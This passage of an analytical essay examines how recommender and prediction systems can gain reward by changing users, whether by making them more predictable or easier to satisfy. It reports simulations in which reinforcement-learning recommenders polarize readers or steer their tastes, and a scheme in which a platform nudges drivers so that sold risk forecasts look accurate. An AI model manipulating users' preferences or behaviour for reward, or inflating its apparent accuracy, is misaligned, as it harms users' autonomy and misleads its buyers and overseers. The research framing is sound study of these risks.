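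Their paper also considers many firms that share a population equally and have the same objective. As the number of firms grows, each has less influence, and the market approaches a performatively stable model, much like the one retraining reaches. If the firms colluded, they would regain the power of a monopoly and could choose the performatively optimal model instead. Under competition, predictions still affect people, but each firm loses its reason to take that effect into account.

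Hardt and colleagues take an example from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, a 21% increase on the second position's average rate of about 0.023. If the adverts one person sees don't affect what others click, this figure is a lower bound on the firm's power over clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment, described in *An engine not a camera*, to measure how far search engines can redirect web traffic by rearranging results. Both studies measure what people click when the order of the page changes, but not what they want on later visits. A recommender would have to change those later wants to make people's preferences steadier.

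A platform could also become more accurate without changing viewers' tastes, by steering the people who supply its content. Hardt and colleagues suggest that it might reward creators for consistent videos, so that each channel's audience is easier to predict.

### Making a forecast come true

Companies that sell predictions have a direct financial reason to care about accuracy. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff uses the term "prediction products" for forecasts that platforms make from data about their users and sell to businesses such as insurers and advertisers. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) analyses how a platform could make its predictions look more accurate by pushing users toward the behaviour it has forecast.

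The main example is an invented ride-sharing or social media company that wants to sell driver risk scores to an insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how much a driver uses the app while driving. The platform forecasts this use for a sample of drivers seven days ahead and gives the insurer the forecasts. During the week, it varies the number, type and delivery of notifications to bring each driver's app use closer to the forecast. At the end of the week, the insurer compares the forecasts with the drivers' behaviour and decides whether to buy.

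A reinforcement learning system could carry out the third step if its reward were based on how closely behaviour matched the fixed forecasts. Shmueli and Tafti note that a data science team might set such a reward maliciously, short-sightedly or by mistake. They present no evidence that any platform does this, and say they aim to provide the notation for studying it.

For drivers with a given profile, they show that

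expected squared error = noise variance + (average behaviour change + model bias)² + model variance.

Noise variance is how much drivers with the same profile differ from their average after the push. Bias is drivers' true average without the push minus the model's average prediction. Model variance is how much the prediction would change if the platform trained the model on a different sample.

Suppose drivers of one kind use the app 8 times an hour on average, and the model's average prediction is 6, so the bias is 2. With a noise variance of 9 and a model variance of 1, the expected error is 9 + 2² + 1 = 14. A push that lowers average use by 2 and cuts the noise variance to 4 reduces the error to 4 + 0² + 1 = 5.

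| What the push does | Noise variance | (Change + bias)² | Model variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Lowers average use by 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Cuts noise variance to 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Lowers average use by 5 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |

A push that is too strong makes the forecasts worse, as the last row shows. With this bias and unchanged noise, lowering the average improves them only if the drop is less than 4.

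Shifting the average only compensates for the model's bias, and an unbiased model would reach the same error of 10 without affecting anyone. More training data could then remove the model variance, but not the remaining 9, which is noise. With the same information about each driver, the error can fall below 9 only if the drivers themselves change. Drivers with the same profile would have to behave more alike, which is a form of homogenization, or each driver would have to behave more regularly from week to week. Large platforms with good models and huge samples have little bias or variance to correct, so most of what they could gain by changing people's behavior would have to come from reducing this noise.

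In this example, the push happens to make drivers safer because the model underestimates their app use. If the model overestimated it, the same method would encourage them to use the app more while driving. The platform would then make its high-risk forecasts come true, even though the insurer wants fewer risky drivers.

The predictions may also be less accurate once the insurer buys them. The platform pushed only the drivers in the sample, and for other drivers the error is still 14. To get an error of 5, the insurer would have to buy the pushes as well as the predictions. It cannot calculate the 14 from the 5 it was shown without knowing the bias and the size of the platform's effect. Ordinary randomized tests are also unlikely to reveal the problem, according to Shmueli and Tafti, because random assignment puts pushed drivers in both groups and the effect cancels out. If the platform pushed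 every driver after the sale, the forecasts would stay accurate, but the insurer would be paying for behaviour the platform helped produce.

A similar failure can occur without any deception. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, give the example of a routing app that tests a new model on selected users in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In their worst case, the test users' behaviour confirms the predictions and everyone else's contradicts them. They prove limits on how large the resulting error can be, which depend partly on the share of people who change their behaviour in response to the model. They illustrate these limits with German employment records, in a setting where predicted risk of long-term unemployment determines who gets job training. As more people are assigned to training, the guarantee on how well the model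 generalizes weakens. A system that changes people thus also makes it harder to draw reliable conclusions from their data, a drawback of steering that the simple examples of investment leave out.

### When accuracy does not pay

A company that sells forecasts can be rewarded almost directly for accuracy, at least until customers discover how it achieved that accuracy. But a recommender rewarded for clicks gets no reward for perfectly predicting that someone won't click.

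Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, separate the objective of forecasting outcomes from that of achieving a particular outcome, such as a click. The first penalizes the squared difference between prediction and outcome, whatever the outcome is, while the second need not depend on the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes the tension between the two as a recurring theme.

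Schools provide an example of the conflict. Many US schools use early warning systems to identify and help students at risk of not graduating. If the help works, these students graduate, and a school that judged its system purely by accuracy would count each of these successes as an error.

Perdomo's example of the event that follows its forecast shows the same conflict when the event is a click. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally accurate, with an error of 0.01 each, but the first leads to one click per hundred visits and the second to 99. A system rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer either. If 100% were unavailable, it would choose 0% over a forecast near 50%, reducing its error from 0.25 to 0.01 but losing about half a click per visit. A system rewarded for clicks would choose the forecast near 50%.

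Many recommenders contain a model that predicts clicks or watch time and use its predictions to choose what to show. Training that model on past records reduces only the learning term, so it creates no pressure to steer people. Engineers would create that pressure if they chose between models by their accuracy after deployment. If they chose by clicks instead, they would favour models that change people in ways that raise clicks, whether or not those people became easier to predict.

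More accurate prediction raises reward when it reduces the reward lost to uncertainty and people like the right item as much as before, as with the reader of news and sport who comes to want only news. But if that reader grew so bored that they clicked on news only 2% of the time, and on sport even less, the result would count as better by accuracy alone. Their clicks would be easier to predict than a keen reader's, with a squared error of about 0.02 compared with 0.09.

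## How does a predictable person differ from one who is easy to satisfy?

Expected reward equals the best attainable reward minus the reward lost to uncertainty, so a site can gain from changing people in two ways. It can make their wants easier to guess, which reduces the loss, or make them click more readily on the items that suit them, which raises the best attainable reward. Either change can happen without the other, and they can work against each other.

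### Four readers

The table compares four readers of a site that shows one item per visit. Served reward is the average number of clicks per visit when the site picks the best item it can without knowing what the reader wants that day.

| Reader | Chance of a click | Served reward | Best attainable reward | Cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: predictable and hard to please | News 0.3, sport 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
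| B: changeable and keen | Wanted kind 0.9, other kind 0.1, equal odds of wanting either | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| C: pleased by anything | 0.8 for either kind | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D: predictable and keen | News 0.9, sport 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

B is the reader from the earlier example who switches between news and sport at random. Turning B into D adds 0.4 clicks a visit, as before, all from lower uncertainty. Turning A into C adds 0.5 clicks a visit without lowering uncertainty, because it was already clear what to show A.

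Turning B into A makes the reader's wants perfectly predictable, but the site gets 0.2 fewer clicks per visit because the best attainable reward falls by 0.6 while the loss from uncertainty falls by only 0.4. A system that maximizes clicks would avoid this change, while a system rewarded only for naming the kind of item a reader wants would favor it.

If the site put news and sport side by side, C would be equally likely to choose either, and no amount of data would help anyone predict the choice. The site still earns 0.8 from C, more than from A or B. So a person can be very easy to satisfy and also as hard as possible to predict.

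The reward lost to uncertainty can fall without the person becoming more predictable. Turning B into C leaves the reader's choices as random as a coin toss, but it removes the whole loss of 0.4 because a wrong guess no longer loses any clicks. The best attainable reward drops by 0.1, so the site gains 0.3 a visit.

This affects which way a long-horizon system would push people. With a discount factor of 0.9, narrowing B's taste to produce D is worth 3.6 clicks, and broadening it to produce C is worth 2.7. If the system gives up at least 0.9 fewer clicks to broaden B's taste than to narrow it, broadening is at least as good an investment. An incentive to change people is therefore not necessarily an incentive to narrow their tastes. Russell's conclusion also requires assuming that the system gives up fewer clicks by narrowing tastes or gains more from it.

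"Predictable" here describes what people want, not whether they click. A always wants news but clicks on it only three times in ten, so the best possible forecast of A's clicks has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, compared with 0.16 for C. A model that forecasts clicks would therefore do worse on A than on C, even though A's wants never change.

### Two wordings in the literature

Research on recommenders often treats these two incentives as one. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), the forerunner of the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, gives making users "more predictable" as its example of manipulation. The description of the accompanying video instead refers to making preferences easy to satisfy, and the 2022 study's abstract also uses "easier to satisfy".

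The introduction to the 2022 study gives two reasons why some preferences might be easier to satisfy than others. More content may be available for them, or they may be stronger, and people engage more with something they love than with something they tolerate.

Both reasons can apply even when there is no uncertainty about what a reader wants. Suppose a site has plenty of good news but little sport, so a reader who always wants sport clicks on its sport items only half the time. This reader is fully predictable, but the site gets only 0.5 clicks a visit, compared with 0.9 from D. Strength of taste works the same way. A and D both always want news, and the site gets 0.6 more clicks a visit from D only because D is keener.

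Making a choice could strengthen a person's tastes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review psychological evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less. This happens most often when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A reader with no settled favourites may therefore be more open to this change than a committed sports fan.

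Later papers differ in which wording they use. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats Russell's point that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable. But in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell himself, credit his book with the claim about making people easier to satisfy.

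The main example is only about making a person easier to satisfy. An AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who at first hates them. The first exposure earns the system −100 and turns Bob into a believer, and each later exposure earns 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that looks far enough ahead accepts the initial loss as an investment in future reward. Bob's reaction is equally certain before and after his conversion, so the investment doesn't make him more predictable.

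*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), a study of Amazon's book recommendations, suggests that a recommender might make tastes harder to change so that customers become more predictable and profitable, and that it might also steer customers toward categories with higher profits. This steering does not require better prediction. If the reward is profit, the best attainable reward rises when a customer buys just as often but from a more profitable category.

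### When less random choice raises reward

The motives to make users more predictable and to make them easier to satisfy coincide in the simulation that Carroll and colleagues built for their 2022 study. They say it is meant to show an incentive to make users more predictable, though in the abstract they write of making users easier to satisfy. The simulation varies how random users' choices are.

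The simulated users face a feed with a mixture of items and must choose one. If two kinds of item are equally common in the feed, the chance of choosing an item is proportional to

e^(βv),

where v is how much the user values the item and β measures how consistently the user picks what they value. Take one item worth 1 to the user and another worth 0. With β = 1, the user picks the better item 73% of the time, and with β = 4, 98% of the time. These are the values of β at the two points in the range of tastes that the simulation makes most rewarding.

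The average value of the user's choice rises from 0.73 to 0.98. The system could have known the user's taste perfectly all along, so the gain is an increase in the best attainable reward. But the user has also become more predictable in the ordinary sense. A system that moves people toward tastes with a higher β makes them both more predictable and easier to satisfy.

The simulation leaves out the two things that the paper's introduction says can make people easier to satisfy, because Carroll and colleagues spread content evenly across the range of tastes and gave every preference the same strength. Their experiment can show whether a system exploits differences in how randomly people choose, but a system might respond differently if content were scarce for some tastes or if some tastes were stronger.

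Making a person's choices less random doesn't always increase reward. If the feed contained only the better item, the user would have to take it, and β would make no difference. A site that shows B one item per visit also gains nothing from more consistent choices while it has to guess what B wants, because the reward lost to uncertainty rises by as much as the best attainable reward does.

The formula also shows why records of choices may not distinguish the motives. Only the product of β and v affects what the user picks. Doubling either the user's enthusiasm or their consistency raises the chance of choosing the better item from 73% to 88%. A record of choices from the same feeds would look identical in the two cases, even though the more enthusiastic user gets twice as much value from each item.

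### Sour grapes

Philosophers have an older account of people who come to want what they can easily get. The social theorist Jon Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences. He analysed them in a chapter of *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) and in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*. The book's title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

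Elster argues against utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he no longer wants them. Elster objects that the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he could not have them, so his lack of interest cannot justify keeping them from him.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams also note, in their introduction to the volume, that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom or the experience needed to want it. Satisfied wants are then a poor sign that a person's life is going well. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) draws on Sen to argue that this problem grows when AI systems shape the preferences they observe. An AI agent could faithfully pursue a person's stated goal while gradually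 narrowing the person's ability to revise it.

Having adaptive preferences is closer to being easy to satisfy than to being predictable. Elster describes someone with the opposite tendency, who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. This person's preference is completely predictable and never satisfied. The fox would be content with any fruit within reach, and might not prefer one to another.

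Elster notes that people who adapt to their limits usually come to think less of what they cannot have, while people who deliberately try to change their wants aim to think better of what they can have. Only a higher opinion of the available items raises clicks on them, so sour-grapes contentment helps a recommender less directly. It could still help a site by making people less likely to leave.

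Suppose A prefers documentaries, which only a rival site offers, and has a one-in-ten chance of leaving before each visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's future visits are worth 0.3 × 0.81/0.19 = 1.3 clicks. If A came to despise documentaries and never left, they would be worth 2.7 clicks, even though A would like the news no more than before.

Elster also separates adaptation from manipulation. Resigned subjects suit their rulers, but Elster, drawing on the historian Paul Veyne, argues that rulers can produce this resignation only if they do not aim at it. Subjects adapt because constant frustration is hard to bear, not because their resignation benefits the rulers. The causal claim about recommenders is stronger. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that led to higher reward, so the benefit to the system can help explain why it keeps changing people, even if no engineer intended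 the change.

The 2022 simulation combines the two processes. Its users gradually shift their preferences toward ones they expect the feed to serve well. They also overestimate how common the most frequent items will be. If 60% of the feed is news and 40% is sport, a user expects future feeds to contain 77% news. The recommender can therefore shift users' preferences toward news by filling the feed with it, without having to persuade anyone that news is good.

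The definition of adaptive preferences determines how many of these changes count. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's sense, people adapt unconsciously to escape the pain of wanting something out of reach. A reader who drifts from sport to news because the feed is full of news may never feel that pain. Wider definitions also cover people whose sense of wellbeing is higher than their circumstances warrant, whatever the cause.

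Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with adaptation. Elster holds that it undermines autonomy, meaning roughly that the resulting wants are not the person's own. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Tore Sandven replies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible need not conflict with autonomy or rationality. For example, someone who gives up an unattainable career and comes to enjoy another may be acting sensibly.

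Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, sides with Elster but finds his explanation incomplete. Elster approves of people who deliberately adjust their wants to their options, and he needs a principled way to separate them from the fox. Colburn argues that pointing to the unconscious nature of the fox's change isn't enough, because hunger and tiredness also produce wants unconsciously and nobody thinks that eating and sleeping threaten autonomy. He proposes that adaptation depends on covert influence, meaning that the preference has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. This criterion applies equally whether the change makes someone predictable or easy to satisfy, and a recommender could exert covert influence in either direction.

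### Telling the motives apart

An experimenter can separate the motives by removing the incentive to make readers predictable and checking whether the system still tries to change them. If the system learns what a reader wants at the start of every visit, uncertainty no longer reduces its reward. It then earns 0.9 from both B and D, so it has no reason to turn B into D. But it earns only 0.3 from A and would gain 0.5 by turning A into C. If it still tries to change readers, it must be doing so to make them easier to satisfy.

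The information has to cover what B wants on the current visit, because telling the system only that B wants news half the time leaves the cost at 0.4. The experimenter also has to retrain the system with the new information, because a system trained without it may keep pushing as it learned to do.

Carroll and colleagues came close to running this test. To speed up training, they gave their system running estimates of each simulated user's preferences, and the long-horizon version still moved users away from their original tastes. This is weak evidence that uncertainty was not the only reason for the steering. The system could in principle have inferred the same estimates from its own records, so providing them removed none of the uncertainty a perfect learner would have faced. The differences in choice randomness also remained, and they would have rewarded steering even if the system had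 known users' tastes completely.

We can test for a shortage of content by enlarging the catalogue. On the site with little sport, a reader who wants sport clicks on it with probability 0.5. Suppose the site adds enough good sport to raise that to 0.9. The table shows how much the site would gain per visit by turning each reader into D, both before and after the addition.

| Reader | Gain with little sport | Gain with plenty of sport |
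|---|---|---|
| Always wants sport | 0.4, all from ease | 0 |
| Switches between news and sport at random | 0.4, half from ease and half from predictability | 0.4, all from predictability |

If a shortage of sport caused the push, the site should stop pushing steady sports fans once the shortage ends. It should keep pushing readers who switch at random, because their choices are still unpredictable. Adding a compromise that everyone likes fairly well, instead of more sport, would also reduce the reward lost to uncertainty, so the test would no longer isolate a shortage of content.

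A larger catalogue can also help show whether readers' tastes changed through adaptation or learning. Elster argues that adaptation, unlike learning, tends to reverse when people's options change back. If a reader who drifted to news returns to sport once good sport is available, the earlier change looks like adaptation, whereas a reader who has discovered a lasting interest in politics will probably keep it. Elster also treats a complete reversal between two options as a warning sign. Even if the fox loses interest in grapes, that gives him no reason to switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries.

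A researcher who cannot alter the system can measure the two quantities. On some visits, the reader says what they want before the site chooses, and the click rate on those visits estimates the best attainable reward. On other visits the site chooses unaided, which gives the served reward. The gap between the two rates is the reward lost because the site is uncertain what the reader wants. If the first rate rises over several months, the reader has become easier to satisfy. If only the gap shrinks, the site may have learned more, the reader's wants may have become steadier, or the reader may mind a wrong guess less.

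*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* warns that it is hard to tell whether a learning system has learned about its users or changed them. Readers' stated wants help distinguish the two, because they stay as varied as before if the system is only learning but become less varied over time if it is steering readers toward predictability. Offering both kinds of item side by side then identifies readers like C, who are happy with either.

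Ordinary click records are a poor substitute because a lukewarm reader who clicks on any item with probability 0.5 has the same average click rates as B, even though the site loses nothing to uncertainty about the lukewarm reader. The site can tell the two readers apart by showing both kinds of item on the same visit. B would click on exactly one of them 82% of the time and the lukewarm reader 50% of the time, assuming that a click on one item doesn't affect the chance of a click on the other.

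Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that the preferences people express when asked what they want depend on the wording of the question and on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. A site that asks its users on every visit may make their wants look steadier than they are, or even make them steadier.

The larger obstacle is the secrecy that Russell described to the Senate. Platforms keep their recommenders proprietary partly to stop people gaming them, according to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). Outsiders cannot retrain these systems or add to their catalogues, but they can run both tests on simulated people whose tastes they choose.

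## Do learning systems find the strategy in simulations?

Researchers have trained learning systems on simulated people to see whether the systems would change them to earn more reward later. Several did, including some that the researchers had set up to pursue only immediate reward. In most experiments the simulated people became easier to satisfy, and only one study isolates the reward for making things easier to predict. In other simulations, people's tastes became just as narrow without any planning by the system.

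### A worse prediction now for easier ones later

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test, involving no people, of whether a learner will accept a higher loss now to make its own task more predictable later. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both is therefore best for the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is not random at all on the next step.

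Suppose both numbers have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its error to 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, but the error on the first drops to 0 from the next step on. The total is 2.25 on the first step and 1.25 on every later one. Each such prediction adds 0.25 to the current error and removes 1 from the error on the next step, so the strategy lowers total discounted error for any discount factor above 0.25, entirely by making the first number predictable.

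An ordinary learner, which adjusts its predictions to reduce the error on the current step, almost never exaggerated in this way. Krueger and colleagues also tested population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this method, large populations often ended up exaggerating, even though each copy still learned only from its current error. Copies that exaggerated had lower errors when the worst were replaced, so they tended to survive. A company that keeps whichever recommender is most accurate after deployment selects in a similar way.

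A second test concerns investment in general. The learner can "cooperate", which loses 0.5 now and adds 1 to the next reward, or refuse. Always cooperating earns 0 per step and always refusing earns −0.5, but a learner with a discount factor of 0 should refuse every time. With that discount factor, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeats its last action, so it mostly compares cooperating after cooperating (reward 0) with refusing after refusing (reward −0.5), which makes cooperation look better for the current step. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system won't invest.

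Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. The recommender chooses the top article and is scored on how accurately it predicts what readers click. Seeing a topic at the top always increases a reader's interest in it, and readers who dislike the top article visit less often. Over 20 trials, recommenders trained with population-based training became accurate sooner than those trained the ordinary way, and their readers' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the population-trained ones caused more change only when they were right more than 60% of the time. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

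Every simulated reader clicks on something, so higher accuracy here means more predictable readers, regardless of how much they enjoy the site. But part of the gain comes from readers leaving rather than changing, and after a few hundred steps typically only one type of reader was left. Driving away readers who are hard to predict raises accuracy, just as converting them does. A site rewarded for clicks would have less reason to drive them away, because it would lose their clicks.

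In a further experiment, Krueger and colleagues kept moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another learner. The swapping brought the unwanted behavior close to the level of ordinary learners in the two simple tests but had little effect on the simulated news site. It is therefore unclear how much of the change in readers' interests came from the incentive. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation makes interests shift under any recommender.

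### People whom it pays to change

The simulation by Carroll and colleagues compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one. Users' tastes and items are directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste. A perfect match is worth 1, an item at right angles 0 and an opposite item −1. Users' tastes start near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their tastes are near 80 degrees than at neighbouring tastes, and much less randomly near 270 degrees.

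Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders with the same algorithm, using a discount factor of 0.99 for one and 0 for the other. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Tastes used to value the items | Long-horizon | Myopic |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.71 |
| Users' initial tastes | −0.08 | 1.99 |
| Tastes users would have developed with random feeds | −1.09 | 2.01 |

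The long-horizon system earned 31% more and concentrated users around 270 degrees, the region of the circle where they choose most consistently. With random feeds, users mostly drifted to a region nearer their initial tastes, around 80 degrees. Judged by those initial tastes, the items users chose under the long-horizon system were worth nothing on balance, because the users had moved so far. To someone at 130 degrees, an item at 80 degrees is worth 0.64, while an item at 270 degrees is worth −0.77.

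The myopic system pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Only the discount factor differed between the two systems, so the long-horizon system's extra push came from valuing later rewards. Less random choices also make these users easier to satisfy, so predictability was not the only possible incentive. Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not all real settings will have this property. Their result is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find the strategy in settings where it increases reward, but it is no evidence of how common such settings are.

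The totals don't show whether the long-horizon system gave up any reward at first. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a case in which the early loss is easy to see. Its recommender shows each of five readers 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong left-winger clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.1. The moderate left-winger clicks left-wing posts with probability 0.3, centrist posts with probability 0.25 and right-wing posts with probability 0.1. Two right-wing readers mirror these, and a centrist clicks centrist posts with probability 0.4 and other posts with probability 0.2.

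Each post from the opposing side makes a partisan reader more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe this rule as a greatly simplified version of field research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

They trained the recommender by Q-learning on readers picked at random, then tested it 10,000 times on each. Its only input was counts of the posts shown and clicked, not the reader's politics. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session trying left-wing and centrist posts. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which few of these readers click, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. With right-wing readers it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. The centrist, whom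 opposing posts do not polarize, got posts that matched their initial tastes. The same three phases appeared with partisan readers who were not used in training.

Showing the strong left-winger one right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks. With 15 left-wing posts still to come, the loss is worthwhile if the right-wing post raises the chance of a click on each by more than 0.02. If the system showed only left-wing posts in the first quarter and then followed the pattern exactly, it could get at most 15 clicks from this reader, compared with 12 from showing left-wing posts throughout. For the moderate left-winger, the figures are 14.25 and 9. The possible gain is larger for the moderate because their interest can rise further.

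The gain seems to have been modest. A crude rule earned similar rewards by showing posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a much less manipulative one worked about as well. The similar rewards also suggest that deliberate polarization added little. The crude rule polarizes readers a little too, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side.

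This experiment is about making people easy to satisfy, and the extra clicks come from keener readers. The readers never change sides, so once the system knows a reader's side, it loses no clicks to uncertainty about what they want. Polarization even makes a wrong guess lose more clicks, because the gap between the strong left-winger's click rates can grow from 0.3 to 0.65. Their clicks on left-wing posts become only slightly easier to forecast. The lowest possible squared error falls from 0.24 at a click probability of 0.4 to 0.19 at 0.75.

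Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Deep neural network versions are more practical at industrial scale but lack that guarantee. The result therefore shows that polarizing readers is the best policy in this small simulation. It is weaker evidence that a commercial system would discover a similar policy from noisy data where tastes take months to change.

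None of these learners was rewarded for manipulation itself. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) instead gave agents rewards designed to make them manipulate simulated users' political beliefs, so the study tests what an operator could do on purpose.

### Narrowing without a plan

A recommender can narrow people's tastes without any incentive to do so. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user who sees five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Whenever the user clicks or ignores an item, their interest in it changes by a small amount that is fixed for that item. The study compared five recommenders:

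- one that picks items at random;
- one that knows the user's current interests and shows the five strongest;
- two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, that estimate interests from clicks while still trying other items;
- one that knows which items grow on the user fastest and shows those, which maximizes clicks in the long run.

Under every recommender except the random one, the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. Only the last recommender accounts for how showing an item changes the user, so the narrowing under the other three is a side effect. The last recommender shifted interests fastest by far, and its lead over the one that shows current favourites is the extra change caused by long-run optimization.

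The user in this simulation becomes both easier to satisfy and more predictable. On Jiang and colleagues' scale, an interest of 1 means a 73% chance of a click and an interest of 5 means a 99% chance, so a user with a few very strong interests clicks on those items nearly every time.

If clicking an item raises interest in it by d, ignoring it lowers interest by d, and the chance of a click is p, then the expected change in interest is d(2p − 1). When d is positive, interest tends to keep growing in items that the user is more likely than not to click. But d was negative for about half the items, so clicking them reduced interest, as if the user were getting bored. Interest in these items tends to return to the neutral point where p is one half. Jiang and colleagues state that interest in every item eventually runs to an extreme, but that doesn't follow from their rule when d is negative.

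A steady supply of new items also weakens the effect. When the catalogue grew by a constant number of items per step, interests no longer became extreme under the random recommender and the two standard algorithms, but they still did under the two recommenders with perfect knowledge. News and video sites add items all the time, so a simulation with a fixed catalogue probably overstates how fast their users' interests would narrow.

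*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* analyses a model in which changing a person's taste takes almost no skill. Tastes and items are again directions, and an item's value is the cosine of the angle between them. Seeing an item moves the person's taste toward it if they like it at all, and away from it if they dislike it.

Suppose a recommender shows the same item on every visit, and the item starts 60 degrees from the person's taste, so it is worth 0.5 to them at first. If each showing pulls the taste toward the item by a tenth of the item's current value, the item is worth 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. Compared with a perfect match on every visit, the recommender loses about 4.5 units of reward in total, however long the person stays. If the person's taste were fixed, it would lose 0.5 on every visit.

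The paper proves that the total loss, or regret, stays below a constant for any item in the correct half of the space, meaning any item the person likes at least slightly. A recommender that doesn't know which half is correct can find out by testing an item repeatedly. Its loss then grows only logarithmically with the number of visits, provided the catalogue contains two items pointing in sufficiently different directions.

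Two people whose tastes lie 60 degrees to either side of an item both end up wanting it, so the recommender can predict both of them without having to find out what they originally liked. The paper calls this local loss of variety "mode collapse". It closely resembles the change Russell describes, but a system can cause it just by repeating something the person mildly likes. Planning could add very little, since in the example even a perfect planner would gain at most 4.5 units over a lifetime of visits.

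This kind of side effect doesn't necessarily benefit anyone. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) found in simulations that training recommendation systems on data already shaped by recommendations made users' behavior more alike without making the recommendations more useful to them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting its influence if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations did not change preferences. This definition separates an incentive from a side effect. An experimenter could apply it by training one copy of a system on people whose tastes respond to recommendations and another on people whose tastes do not, then having both copies serve the responsive people. Any narrowing of tastes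 under the second copy is a side effect, and any further narrowing under the first is due to the incentive.

A myopic system is a simpler comparison, but Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning result shows that a system with a discount factor of 0 may still invest in future reward. A random recommender is also a useful comparison, because people's tastes drift in several of these models even when items are shown at random.

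### What the simulated people are like

The results depend heavily on how the researchers assume people respond. In one version of their model, Jiang and colleagues multiply interest in an item by 1 + k each time the system shows it. After 20 showings, an interest of 1 grows to 6.7 if k = 0.1 and shrinks to 0.12 if k = −0.1. A recommender would do well to repeat the item in the first case and offer something else in the second.

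| Assumed effect of showing an item | Where | Strategy it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in a liked item grows | *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* | Repeat something the person likes |
| Tastes move toward what the feed serves well | Carroll and colleagues | Fill the feed with content for more rewarding tastes |
| Opposing content strengthens existing loyalties | Kasirzadeh and Evans | Show the other side first, then the person's own |
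| Interest fades with repetition | Jiang and colleagues, with k = −0.1 | Vary the items |

Some of these assumptions conflict. A feed full of right-wing posts would draw left-wing readers to the right under Carroll and colleagues' assumption, but would make them more left-wing under Kasirzadeh and Evans's. A strategy learned on one population could therefore backfire on the other, and a real audience probably contains both kinds of people.

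People may also adjust their behavior once they realize that a feed is influencing them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares three ways of responding to the same recommender, which keeps promoting a view of 1 to someone whose opinion starts at −1, on a scale from −1 to 1. If this person always clicks, their opinion settles at a weighted average of the two views, which is 0.4 when the original opinion has a weight of 0.3. If they click less and less often, their opinion returns to −1. A third strategy keeps the change in their opinion within a limit they choose.

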